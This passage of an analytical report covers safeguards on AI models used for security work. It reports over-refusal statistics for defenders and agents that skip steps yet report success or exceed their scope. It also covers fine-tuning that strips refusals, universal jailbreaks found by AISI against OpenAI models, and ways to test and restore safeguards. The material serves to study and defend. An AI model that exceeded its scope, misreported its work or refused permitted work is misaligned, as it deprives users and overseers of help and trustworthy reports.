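Software makers can't avoid the problem so easily, because the people who repair a flaw have to understand it. They can keep the fix out of public view until the release is ready, or shorten the time between the fix becoming public and the release. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, so a hospital may be unable to install a patch quickly. It would then be more useful to pair attack information with advice to isolate the device from the network than with advice to update it.

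### When pairing reduces risk

Pairing attack information with defences can reduce risk when the defence replaces the dangerous detail, as a finished patch does, or when the answer is useful only to someone with the owner's access. It may also help when the attack information is already public and gives attackers little extra help, if the defensive advice leads someone to repair a system sooner.

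If the model gives a stranger a working exploit, adding repair steps helps honest users but doesn't prevent misuse. Safety depends on whether the developer has checked who is asking and whether the code stays on the test system. Repair steps are still worth including for an authorized tester, because the head of IT can act on a report that includes a tested repair.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The ENISA and Glasswing figures are counts of flaws and fixes, and Xiao and colleagues count exploits. None of them compares people who received a paired answer with people who received only the attack information or only the defence. Researchers could test this directly by giving defenders each kind of answer and measuring how quickly and correctly they repair a system, while a separate group tries to attack an isolated copy using the same answers. If the paired answer helped defenders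 but helped attackers just as much as the attack information alone, pairing would have made the answer more useful but not safer.

Developers could also publish how many suggested patches maintainers accept, how many of those break something else, and how long users take to install them. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer publishes a fix, even though the hospital's server may still be exposed.

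## Safeguards in models that organisations host themselves

The hospital could avoid the access programmes by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own server. No outside company would then check the tester's identity, screen her requests, close her account or hold a record of the hospital's unpatched weaknesses. Apart from any refusals the model learned in training, the hospital would have to supply every safeguard itself.

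A hospital that hosts its own model couldn't rely much on the model's trained refusals, because someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. The model's maker also can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded. The hospital's own safeguards can restrain its staff, a thief with a stolen staff account, and an agent that exceeds its instructions. They don't restrain a criminal group that runs its own copy of the model, because the group can leave the safeguards out.

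### Instructions and checks

The easiest safeguard to add is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the host's software puts in front of every conversation. The hospital might write:

> You help the hospital's security staff. If checking versions and settings would answer the question, offer that instead of exploit code. Before you write exploit code, ask which system it is for and request proof that the owner has authorized the test. Keep every demonstration harmless.

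These instructions help honest users. The tester would probably get a configuration check first, and the question about authorization would remind a forgetful colleague to ask for permission. But a thief with a nurse's stolen login can type a false answer or paste in a forged letter, and the system prompt gives the model no way to check either.

Other layers can draw on facts from outside the conversation.

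| Layer | A possible setting at the hospital | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions above | Nothing about the user or the owner's consent |
| Added classifier | Block malware for everyone, and exploit code for everyone but the tester | What the text probably contains |
| User roles | Give exploit help only to the tester's account, which requires a security key | Which account sent the request |
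| Tool permissions | Compare each command's address and date with the signed scope record | Whether the action falls within the hosts and dates the owner approved |
| Logs | Store them on a machine that neither the tester nor the agent can alter | Afterwards, which account asked for what, and what the agent did |

The role and the scope record together come close to verifying authorization. The hospital is better placed than Anthropic or OpenAI to make both checks, because it employs the tester, owns the staging server and can ask the head of IT in person. But tool permissions cover only what the agent does. If the model displays exploit code, someone can copy it and run it elsewhere, so the hospital still needs to limit who can ask for such code.

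Whoever administers the model can switch off all these layers. In a small IT department, that person may also be the tester, in which case someone else should control the firewall and the logs.

### What Cisco's security model shows about prompts and filters

Cisco publishes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, an open-weight model for security work, and tested how much a system prompt and a filter change its behaviour. The company started from a version of Meta's Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained it on security text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* that the model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning.

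The team gave the model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test covering subjects including hate speech, fraud, self-harm and malware. Without a system prompt, the model handled 54.25% of them safely and failed on 183. A system prompt raised the safe share to 93%, leaving 28 failures. With Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight filter for requests and answers, the share reached 98.25%, leaving seven failures.

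A few paragraphs of instructions therefore made more difference than the filter did. But if an organisation downloads the model and leaves out the prompt, the model helps with nearly half of these requests. Yang and colleagues strongly recommend adding a filter or other moderation as well.

The result is weak evidence about dual-use work, because most of HarmBench isn't about hacking. The test also doesn't count wrongful refusals, so a filter that blocked all security questions could score just as well. A general filter on the hospital's server might stop the tester from pasting in an attacker's commands, as a hosted one might, but the hospital could at least change the rule.

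Other open security models include DeepHat, formerly called WhiteRabbitNeo, and the Primus models. Yang and colleagues compare their own model with these on security knowledge but give no safety scores for DeepHat or Primus. An organisation would have to test them before assuming that they refuse any requests.

### What training on security data does to refusals

An organisation can also fine-tune a model it hosts, training it further on its own examples. This can weaken the model's safeguards, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* reported in 2023. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) examined the effect of fine-tuning with security data.

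Its dataset holds 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers on subjects such as malware analysis, simulated phishing and zero-day flaws. The researchers used it to fine-tune seven open models: Phi 3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 70B. Before and after fine-tuning, they attacked each model using tests based on the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks in applications built on language models.

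After security training, all seven models became less safe under every kind of attack. The largest published drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose score for resisting prompt injection (text that diverts a model from its operator's instructions) fell from 0.95 to 0.15 out of 1. The models also learned a lot about security from the training, and the best of them answered 92.5% of questions correctly on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge.

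The researchers deliberately included malicious material, so the study can't show what would happen if the hospital fine-tuned a model on patch notes and firewall logs. Resisting prompt injection is also different from refusing to write an exploit, though a model that loses one ability may well lose the other.

The same team came closest to replicating this result in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). They tested four models with a different set of automated attacks, and again all of them became less safe after fine-tuning. Mistral 7B's failure rate against prompt injection rose from 9.1% to 68.7%. The team also reworded the training examples to include safety precautions, and reported that models trained on these could stay as safe as before or become safer.

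Results from models that other people had fine-tuned are more mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's own instruction-trained version. On average, the eight scored 4.8 points worse on cyber misuse, but most of that gap comes from one of them, the raw model from before Meta's instruction training. The other seven averaged only about 0.6 points worse, and four of them scored safer than Meta's version.

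One of the four, CyberXP_Agent, is a security model. It scored 16 points safer on cyber misuse and was 10 points less prone to refuse harmless requests. But it also lost 10 points on general knowledge and reasoning, so it may look safer partly because it is less able to give a useful harmful answer. The four models are also very small, and one example can't establish a rule, but it does show that security fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards. A host therefore has to test each model again after training it.

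### Keeping or restoring refusals

Some remedies act during training. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trace the damage to changes in the internal patterns that a model uses to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Their method holds those patterns steady while the model learns its new task, and they report that attacks then succeed about as rarely as on the original model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) deals with companies that fine-tune models on data their customers supply. Its method aims to keep the model refusing requests for malicious code, even if the customer's data is harmful, by supervising the training with trusted safety examples.

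The hospital may instead download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi offer a small add-on for this case. They compare the original model's activations on different kinds of prompt to find a pattern associated with safe behaviour. The add-on then strengthens that pattern in the fine-tuned model without retraining it. The same add-on works for many models fine-tuned from the same original.

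In the Llama group, general safety had fallen by 4.9 points on average, and the add-on raised it by about 8.5. Across all four measures (general safety, cyber misuse, wrongful refusals and general ability), the add-on recovered about 55% of the loss. In a second group, based on Alibaba's Qwen, safety also improved, but wrongful refusals or general ability worsened more sharply.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related repair called SPECTRA, which pushes the model more strongly towards refusal the more its activations resemble those that harmful prompts produce. On a medical version of Llama 2, a simpler form of the repair cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. Ordinary harmful requests already failed every time before the repair, so that model had less safety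 to restore than the title suggests.

Chhabra and colleagues tested medical, legal and financial models but no security models. Security may be harder because defenders' prompts closely resemble attackers' prompts, so a push based on resemblance could affect both.

All these methods work only if the organisation hosting the model is willing to use them. Han and Takahashi designed their add-on so that an operator can remove it as easily as attach it, and they don't claim it withstands an attacker with access to the model's internals.

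### How far open models trail

Authorization checks on a hosted model restrict access to a capability only until people can download another model that has it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at 4 to 7 months for two leading open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months.

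AISI paired each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The gap was wider in a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models of its time, so V4-Pro's lag was longer than the headline range. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

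The open models' own safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, which malware analysts also need, but AISI still completed its evaluation. At advertised prices, both models were also cheaper than Opus 4.6, which cost about $85 for one full run of the network exercise, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro.

The estimate describes how quickly open models caught up with closed models released by February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If the same delay applied, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026.

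AISI's measurements contradict the claim in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* that GLM-5.2 is already on a par with Mythos. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. It helped with exploit development and attacks without objection.

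### Time for repairs, or a burden on defenders

AISI calls the delay "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders repair those flaws. Nearly seven months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

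The opposite reading is that safeguards hinder defenders while attackers use models that have none. SANS thinks attackers are probably already using open models to get round commercial restrictions, but offers no measurements. The best-documented case of a safeguard hindering a defender comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems.

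At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. The case shows that safeguards can block a victim while it is responding to an attack. It is not evidence that criminals had turned to open models, because the attackers proved to be OpenAI's own agents. Prior approval under an access programme might have prevented the blocks, but a company can't rely on getting approval during a break-in.

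Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, likewise thinks guardrails are worth fighting for, though he calls it a losing battle because some developers will always leave them out.

Which reading is right depends on the task. Open models could already analyse an attacker's logs in July, so blocking that work on a hosted model didn't hinder attackers, and it delayed Hugging Face when it was short of time. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, open models still couldn't do the most difficult exploit development, so a gate on that work withholds help that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Demonstrating the hospital's portal flaw probably falls between these two cases. Once the thief can download a model that can write the demonstration,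 refusing to write it for the tester does little to protect the hospital.

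## Measuring wrongful refusals and harmful answers

To know whether a safeguard is worth its cost, a developer has to measure how often it stops attackers and how often it stops people like the hospital's tester. Either number alone is easy to perfect, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer and a model that answers everything never wrongly refuses. A fair test therefore reports two rates for the same model and settings:

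wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests tested

harmful answer rate = harmful requests that received real help / all harmful requests tested

Neither rate shows what share of everyday blocks are mistakes, since that also depends on how rare attackers are.

Many safety tests report only how often a model gives harmful answers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that HarmBench, which Cisco used to test its security model, counts every refusal as a success. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), an early exception, used synthetic examples to measure a "false refusal rate" for security requests. Among later benchmarks, OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS also measures successful jailbreaks.

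### Changing one fact at a time

If a harmless request and a harmful one also differ in subject, length and tone, nobody can tell which difference caused the refusal. Changing a single fact in one request avoids this problem. The table changes one fact in the hospital's request, under a policy that requires proof of permission before the model writes exploit code.

| Version of the request | Right response | Possible error |
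|---|---|---|
| Valid scope record for the staging server | The harmless demonstration | Wrongful refusal |
| No record | A configuration check | Harmful answer if the model writes the exploit |
| No record, but a typed claim of permission | The same configuration check | Harmful answer if the claim unlocks the exploit; wrongful refusal if it costs the tester the check |
| A record that expired yesterday | A request for a new end date | Harmful answer if the model goes ahead |
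| A valid record, but the request adds copying patient data | The demonstration without the copying | Either, depending on which part the model refuses |

The model needs a way to distinguish the first version from the third, so the test should confirm permission through a channel the user can't write to, such as the software that checks the scope record. If every version is just text in a prompt, a real letter and a forged one look the same, and the test measures only how the model responds to wording.

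Matched versions also make the arithmetic simple. Take *n* pairs of requests, identical except that one of each pair has valid permission. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model writes the exploit only with permission, and *c* the number in which it does so only without:

effect of permission = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose that in 100 pairs the model writes the exploit for both versions 60 times, for neither 10 times, only with permission 25 times, and only without it 5 times. The model helped 85 of the authorized testers and 65 of the senders who had shown no permission, so the effect is 0.20, far below the ideal of 1.

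### Testing agents and checking labels

Testing a model on single questions can miss errors that matter in a long task. An agent checking a staging server might finish within its scope, stop and report that it was blocked, skip a step and report success, or attack something outside its scope. An agent that skips a step and reports success looks like one that finished, unless the tester compares its report with the log.

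The test should also record when a block occurs. A block at the first prompt gives an attacker nothing, but a block at the last step may come after the model has done most of the work. If another model takes over after a block, the test should score the answer the user finally receives. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Claude Opus 4.8 on security tasks, because the classifiers pass those tasks to the older model.

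People have to check two labels for each test item. The first is whether the request was legitimate, and the second is whether the reply refused it, helped, or gave harmful help. Linder and colleagues' technical ratings could help with the first label, but they can't settle it for the hospital, because the label also has to account for the head of IT's permission, which isn't part of the request's technical content.

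At least two experts should label each item without knowing which model replied. They will agree on some items by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Items that the experts still disagree on after discussion belong in a separate group, because refusing one isn't clearly right or wrong.

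### Refusals at a student defence competition

The most detailed study of wrongful refusals in security work uses requests from real defenders. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Campbell's team at the AI company Scale AI analysed 2,390 single-message conversations from the event, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Because the organisers had authorised the competition, the team treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as wrongful.

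The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused more often when a request contained terms associated with attacks, and when the student claimed to have permission.

| Feature of the request | Refused with the feature | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
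| A statement of authorization in a request that also has an offensive term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues worry most about autonomous defensive agents, which can't easily rephrase a request. Their example is an agent that must analyse malware and then harden the infected system. At the competition's refusal rates, about 63% of such agents would meet at least one refusal if refusals of the two tasks were independent.

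To find out what triggered the refusals, the team trained small classifiers to predict them. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Given one refused and one accepted request, it picked out the refused one 82.7% of the time. Another classifier, which used only the presence of offensive terms or a claim of authorization, did so 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concludes that refusals depended on how closely a request's overall meaning resembled harmful content, and that single words mattered mainly because they increased that resemblance.

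That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is partly lopsided because offensive terms were rare. The published percentages imply that only about 118 requests, or one in twenty, contained such a term, and that these produced 36 of the 291 refusals. Offensive terms therefore can't predict most refusals, however strongly they affect the requests that contain them.

### What the competition study can't show

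The 30.5% and 11.2% figures compare all the requests that contained a listed term with all those that didn't. The paper's summary describes the second group as "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but the requests weren't matched in pairs. Students who wrote "exploit" probably asked for riskier things on average, so the word and the task may both have contributed to the difference.

The same problem affects the authorization result. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers also make them. Students may also have mentioned permission mostly when they knew their request sounded bad.

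The team tested this by having a language model remove the claims of authorization from the requests. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the original comparison, but models don't always give the same reply twice. If the team reworded only the requests that a model had already refused, the model would have answered some of them on a second attempt anyway. The experiment needed a control in which the models received the original wording again, but the paper doesn't describe one.

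One of the reworded requests also shows how hard it is to label refusals as wrongful. A student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors for a try-out. Llama refused the original request but answered a reworded version that called the try-out a "cybersecurity challenge". The study counts the refusal as wrongful because the request came from the competition. But an intruder would want the same tool, and the model had no way to check who was asking.

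For the same reason, a model shouldn't necessarily help more when a user types a claim of permission. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should take authorization into account, which makes sense if someone has verified it. An unverified claim should ideally make little difference. The 2024 models were therefore wrong to treat it as a bad sign, but a model that believed every claim would be more dangerous.

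Some of the results are based on few requests. Only about ten requests seem to have included both an offensive term and a claim of authorization, and the models refused five of them, so the underlying refusal rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, which includes the 28.7% rate for requests without the claim. The rate for hardening may be just as uncertain, since 7 refusals out of 16 requests would produce it.

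The team detected refusals with a list of phrases. One of them, "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful explanation, while a vague and useless answer may contain none of the phrases. To check the method, three authors labelled 200 replies by hand. Their majority label matched the software's 80% of the time (kappa 0.60). The software counted 50% of these replies as refusals and the people counted 35%, so the software wrongly flagged 35 replies as refusals and missed 5 actual refusals.

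The paper's rates aren't necessarily upper bounds, although it calls them that for this reason. Refusals made up a far larger share of the 200 replies than of the full set, where the software labeled only 12.2% as refusals. If the sample was deliberately split equally between refusals and other replies, and the same error rates held elsewhere, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals were real and the software missed about 105 others. The true total would then be about 294, almost the same as the published 291, even though many individual labels would be wrong.

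The study also contains no harmful requests, so it can't show whether Llama refused less often because it judged better or because its safeguards were weaker. It doesn't report whether teams that received more refusals scored lower, though its methods section describes that comparison. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the hospital's tester would experience now.

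### Both errors on newer models

In September 2026, Anthropic published results on wrongful refusals and harmful answers for newer models. It used 61 malicious requests and 61 that its policy permits, such as testing websites for vulnerabilities and interpreting penetration test output. Each model received every request ten times inside Claude Code.

| Model | Permitted requests it failed to complete | Malicious requests it failed to refuse |
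|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% | 9.3% |

Opus 5 completed the most permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones, while Sonnet 5 completed the fewest permitted requests. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes a similar trade-off between generations, with Sonnet 5 refusing malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refusing more often. The trade-off isn't exact, since Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5 on malicious requests and completed more permitted ones.

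Each of the four models failed on at most 3.1% of permitted requests. This is much lower than the competition's refusal rate, but the requests were different, and Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers that screen ordinary users' traffic. The results therefore reflect what the models learned in training, and real users might be blocked more often.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real difference between models. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 differ on malicious requests by about two replies out of 610. Opus 5 refused about 41 fewer than Mythos 5.1, but just five prompts that Opus 5 always answered and Mythos 5.1 always refused could account for that gap.

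Newer models may also react differently to claims of permission. Anthropic's automated audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This would look like an improvement in a test that used only legitimate requests, as the competition study did.

Anthropic tests its classifiers separately. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a set of harmful examples, so that test can't measure any further improvement. Another test used real requests for help finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic sampled through its monitoring probes and graded with a language model. Harmful requests that the probes missed would probably not be in the sample, so the result could overstate how much the safeguards catch. For defensive coding, Anthropic sampled traffic from two older models and again used a language model to decide which sessions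 were purely defensive. Having experts check a few hundred of these labels would show how reliable they are.

### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, compares how often its models comply.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
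| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Sol completed 1.5% of requests with the standard filters and 2.0% without them, so nearly all the refusals came from its training. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used. If it used only 200, the difference would be a single request.

The small step doesn't show that the filters are weak, because when Sol refuses a request, we can't tell whether the filter would have blocked it. To measure the filters separately, OpenAI could run GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's standard filters. A drop in completion from 95% to 5% would mean that the filters block nearly everything without help from the model's training, while a rate still near 95% would mean that they add almost nothing on these tasks.

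The result also isn't representative of all security work. The filters mattered far more for simple proof-of-concept exploits, and the hospital's request is closer to those than to a chained attack.

Whether a low completion rate is good depends on who sends the requests. Sol's 1.5% would be good and GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% bad if the requests came from thieves, but the reverse would be true if they came from authorized testers. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized red teaming and penetration testing, so its 57.3% suggests many wrongful refusals. However, the test doesn't label individual requests as legitimate or harmful, so its results can't be used to calculate the rate of wrongful refusals or of harmful answers.

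A model can also complete a request without succeeding at it, because the exploit may not work. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. So the model that refused least was not the most capable on every task. Sol's result also shows that it will develop exploits in some settings, even though it refuses 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests.

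### Anthropic's results by access tier

Anthropic's test of its access tiers does measure whether the model completes the task. It uses CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage operations that Anthropic added to its published evaluations in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5. For the October launch of the new tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of the benchmark's ten challenges under each set of safeguards, and Help Net Security reported the results. The last column is calculated from those results, as explained below.

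| Access | Trials blocked | Trials that succeeded | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0% to 7% |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 | 3% to 19% |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 54% to 79% |

Anthropic describes the programme as offering "reduced blocking classifiers". The model was the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the safeguards or from chance. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which is practically the same as 34 out of 50. The remaining Red Team safeguards therefore took away little or none of the model's ability on these tasks. Anthropic must have run a different number of trials for the comparison without safeguards, because 67.6% of 50 is 33.8 successes.

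The 46 blocked trials under Defense Access don't measure wrongful refusals, because that tier doesn't cover penetration testing and Anthropic may have intended to block most of these operations. The four successes might be harmful answers that the safeguards missed, or operations that Anthropic was willing to allow. A more useful test for the hospital would be to give the Defense tier malware samples, intruders' logs and flaws to confirm on a staging server, and count how often it blocked these tasks.

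All four unblocked trials succeeded, which may be luck. If unblocked trials succeed 68% of the time, as they did under Red Team Access, all four would succeed about one time in five. But the classifiers may also miss more of the operations that are easy for Opus 5.5, and so let through the attempts most likely to succeed.

### How much 50 trials can show

Under Defense Access, 4 of 50 attempts succeeded (8%). The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 19%. The observed rate of zero for users without access is also uncertain, because a safeguard that lets through one attempt in 50 on average would still often let through none in 50 attempts.

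These ranges assume that the trials are independent, and they aren't. Five attempts at one challenge share the same target, instructions and obstacles. The four successes could all have come from a single easy challenge or from four different ones. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials the results are worth:

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

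Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of attempts at each challenge, and ρ measures how similar the results of those attempts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 50 trials, five attempts at each challenge and an invented ρ of 0.5, the effective number of trials is 50 / 3, or about 17, and the range for Defense Access widens to roughly 2% to 30%. If ρ were 1, the effective number would be ten.

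The tiers still differ after this correction. With the same ρ, the range for Red Team Access is about 44% to 85%, which doesn't overlap the range for Defense Access. The exact rates are much less certain than the difference between the tiers. More attempts at the same ten challenges wouldn't help much, because ten challenges can cover only a few of the operations a real attacker or tester might try. The test also covers only Opus 5.5, while Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 at every tier.

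### What an independent test would need

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other recent models come from the companies that sell them. The companies chose the tasks and settings, scored the replies and decided which results to publish. The numbers may still be accurate, but OpenAI was advertising a product when it reported the 95%, and Anthropic was arguing that its tiers were safe to expand.

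An outside team would need accounts at each access level, with the same safeguards that ordinary customers get. An independent researcher can't get all of these accounts alone, because Anthropic accepts only organisations at its two upper tiers. The developers would also have to agree not to ban the team for sending the harmful half of the test. They shouldn't see the prompts beforehand or know which accounts belong to the testers, because they could adjust the safeguards for those prompts or accounts.

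Working defenders should write the legitimate requests, each paired with a harmful request that differs in one fact. The team should test agents on isolated systems, where it can check whether an exploit or a repair works. The published results should include the number of prompts, the result for each task and the expert labels, so that others can calculate the uncertainty.

The test also has to be large. If none of *n* independent harmful requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 requests, all without a harmful answer. Measuring a wrongful refusal rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 different legitimate requests.

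The hospital could run a much smaller version before it depends on a model. The tester could send 30 requests from last month's work, under the access level the hospital expects to use, and count the refusals. If the model refused none of them, the true refusal rate for such work could still be about one in ten. But even from a few refusals, she would learn which tasks need another tool.

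## Finding and fixing weaknesses in the safeguards

Benchmarks test safeguards on requests written in advance, but attackers look for requests that nobody anticipated. Developers therefore also ask people to attack their safeguards and report what gets through, a practice called red-teaming. When a tester finds a way past the safeguards, the developer reproduces the failure, rates its severity and repairs it, and then the tester tries again.

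The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team shares findings with the company concerned. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," its leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI and AISI went through this cycle repeatedly between May and the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations of its systems for AISI to attack.

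Makers of ordinary software have long handled flaws in a similar way. In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods could help with generative AI. Fixes to safeguards are usually less reliable than fixes to ordinary software. The patch for the hospital's portal removes a mistake from the code, so the published attack should fail every time. A safeguard is usually a trained model that classifies requests by their resemblance to examples. Further training makes it more likely to catch the reported attack and others like it, but rarely guarantees that it will.

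### Tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the security safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak took AISI's experts six hours to develop and worked on every malicious security request that OpenAI flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final fix worked. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT.

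AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, in several rounds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for security requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. The jailbroken model also seemed to perform as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

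These failures are fairly strong evidence because OpenAI reported them in its own launch document and had no reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI improved the system in response to each round, but AISI found another universal jailbreak in the next. This suggests that although the repairs may have stopped particular techniques, they hadn't made universal jailbreaks hard for AISI to find.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years of running one Nvidia A100 chip continuously. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks that can take an agent hundreds of steps.

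| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the safeguards before repair | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the repaired safeguards | 0% |

The first two scores are almost equal, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The safeguards stopped most of the tasks even before the repair and all of them afterwards, though the 0% applies only to this attack.

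Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The results for GPT-6 Astra in September look better. OpenAI first tried jailbreaks from earlier testing, then systematic variations of known attacks. Neither produced an exploit that counted as a success on ExploitBench. But new automated searches found jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

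Those criteria had changed since GPT-5.6. In July, a jailbreak passed the first screening as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and preserve the model's ability to do the task. Fewer jailbreaks will meet a stricter definition, even if the safeguards are no stronger. OpenAI also describes giving the testers less inside information. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the monitor's reasoning, while the Astra testers learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

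The jailbreak testing that OpenAI describes in the Astra card includes none by AISI. AISI's published test of Astra concerned an agent that exceeded its scope while its classifiers were off. Neither the card's account nor this test shows whether AISI's experts could still find a universal jailbreak within hours.

### What expert hours measure

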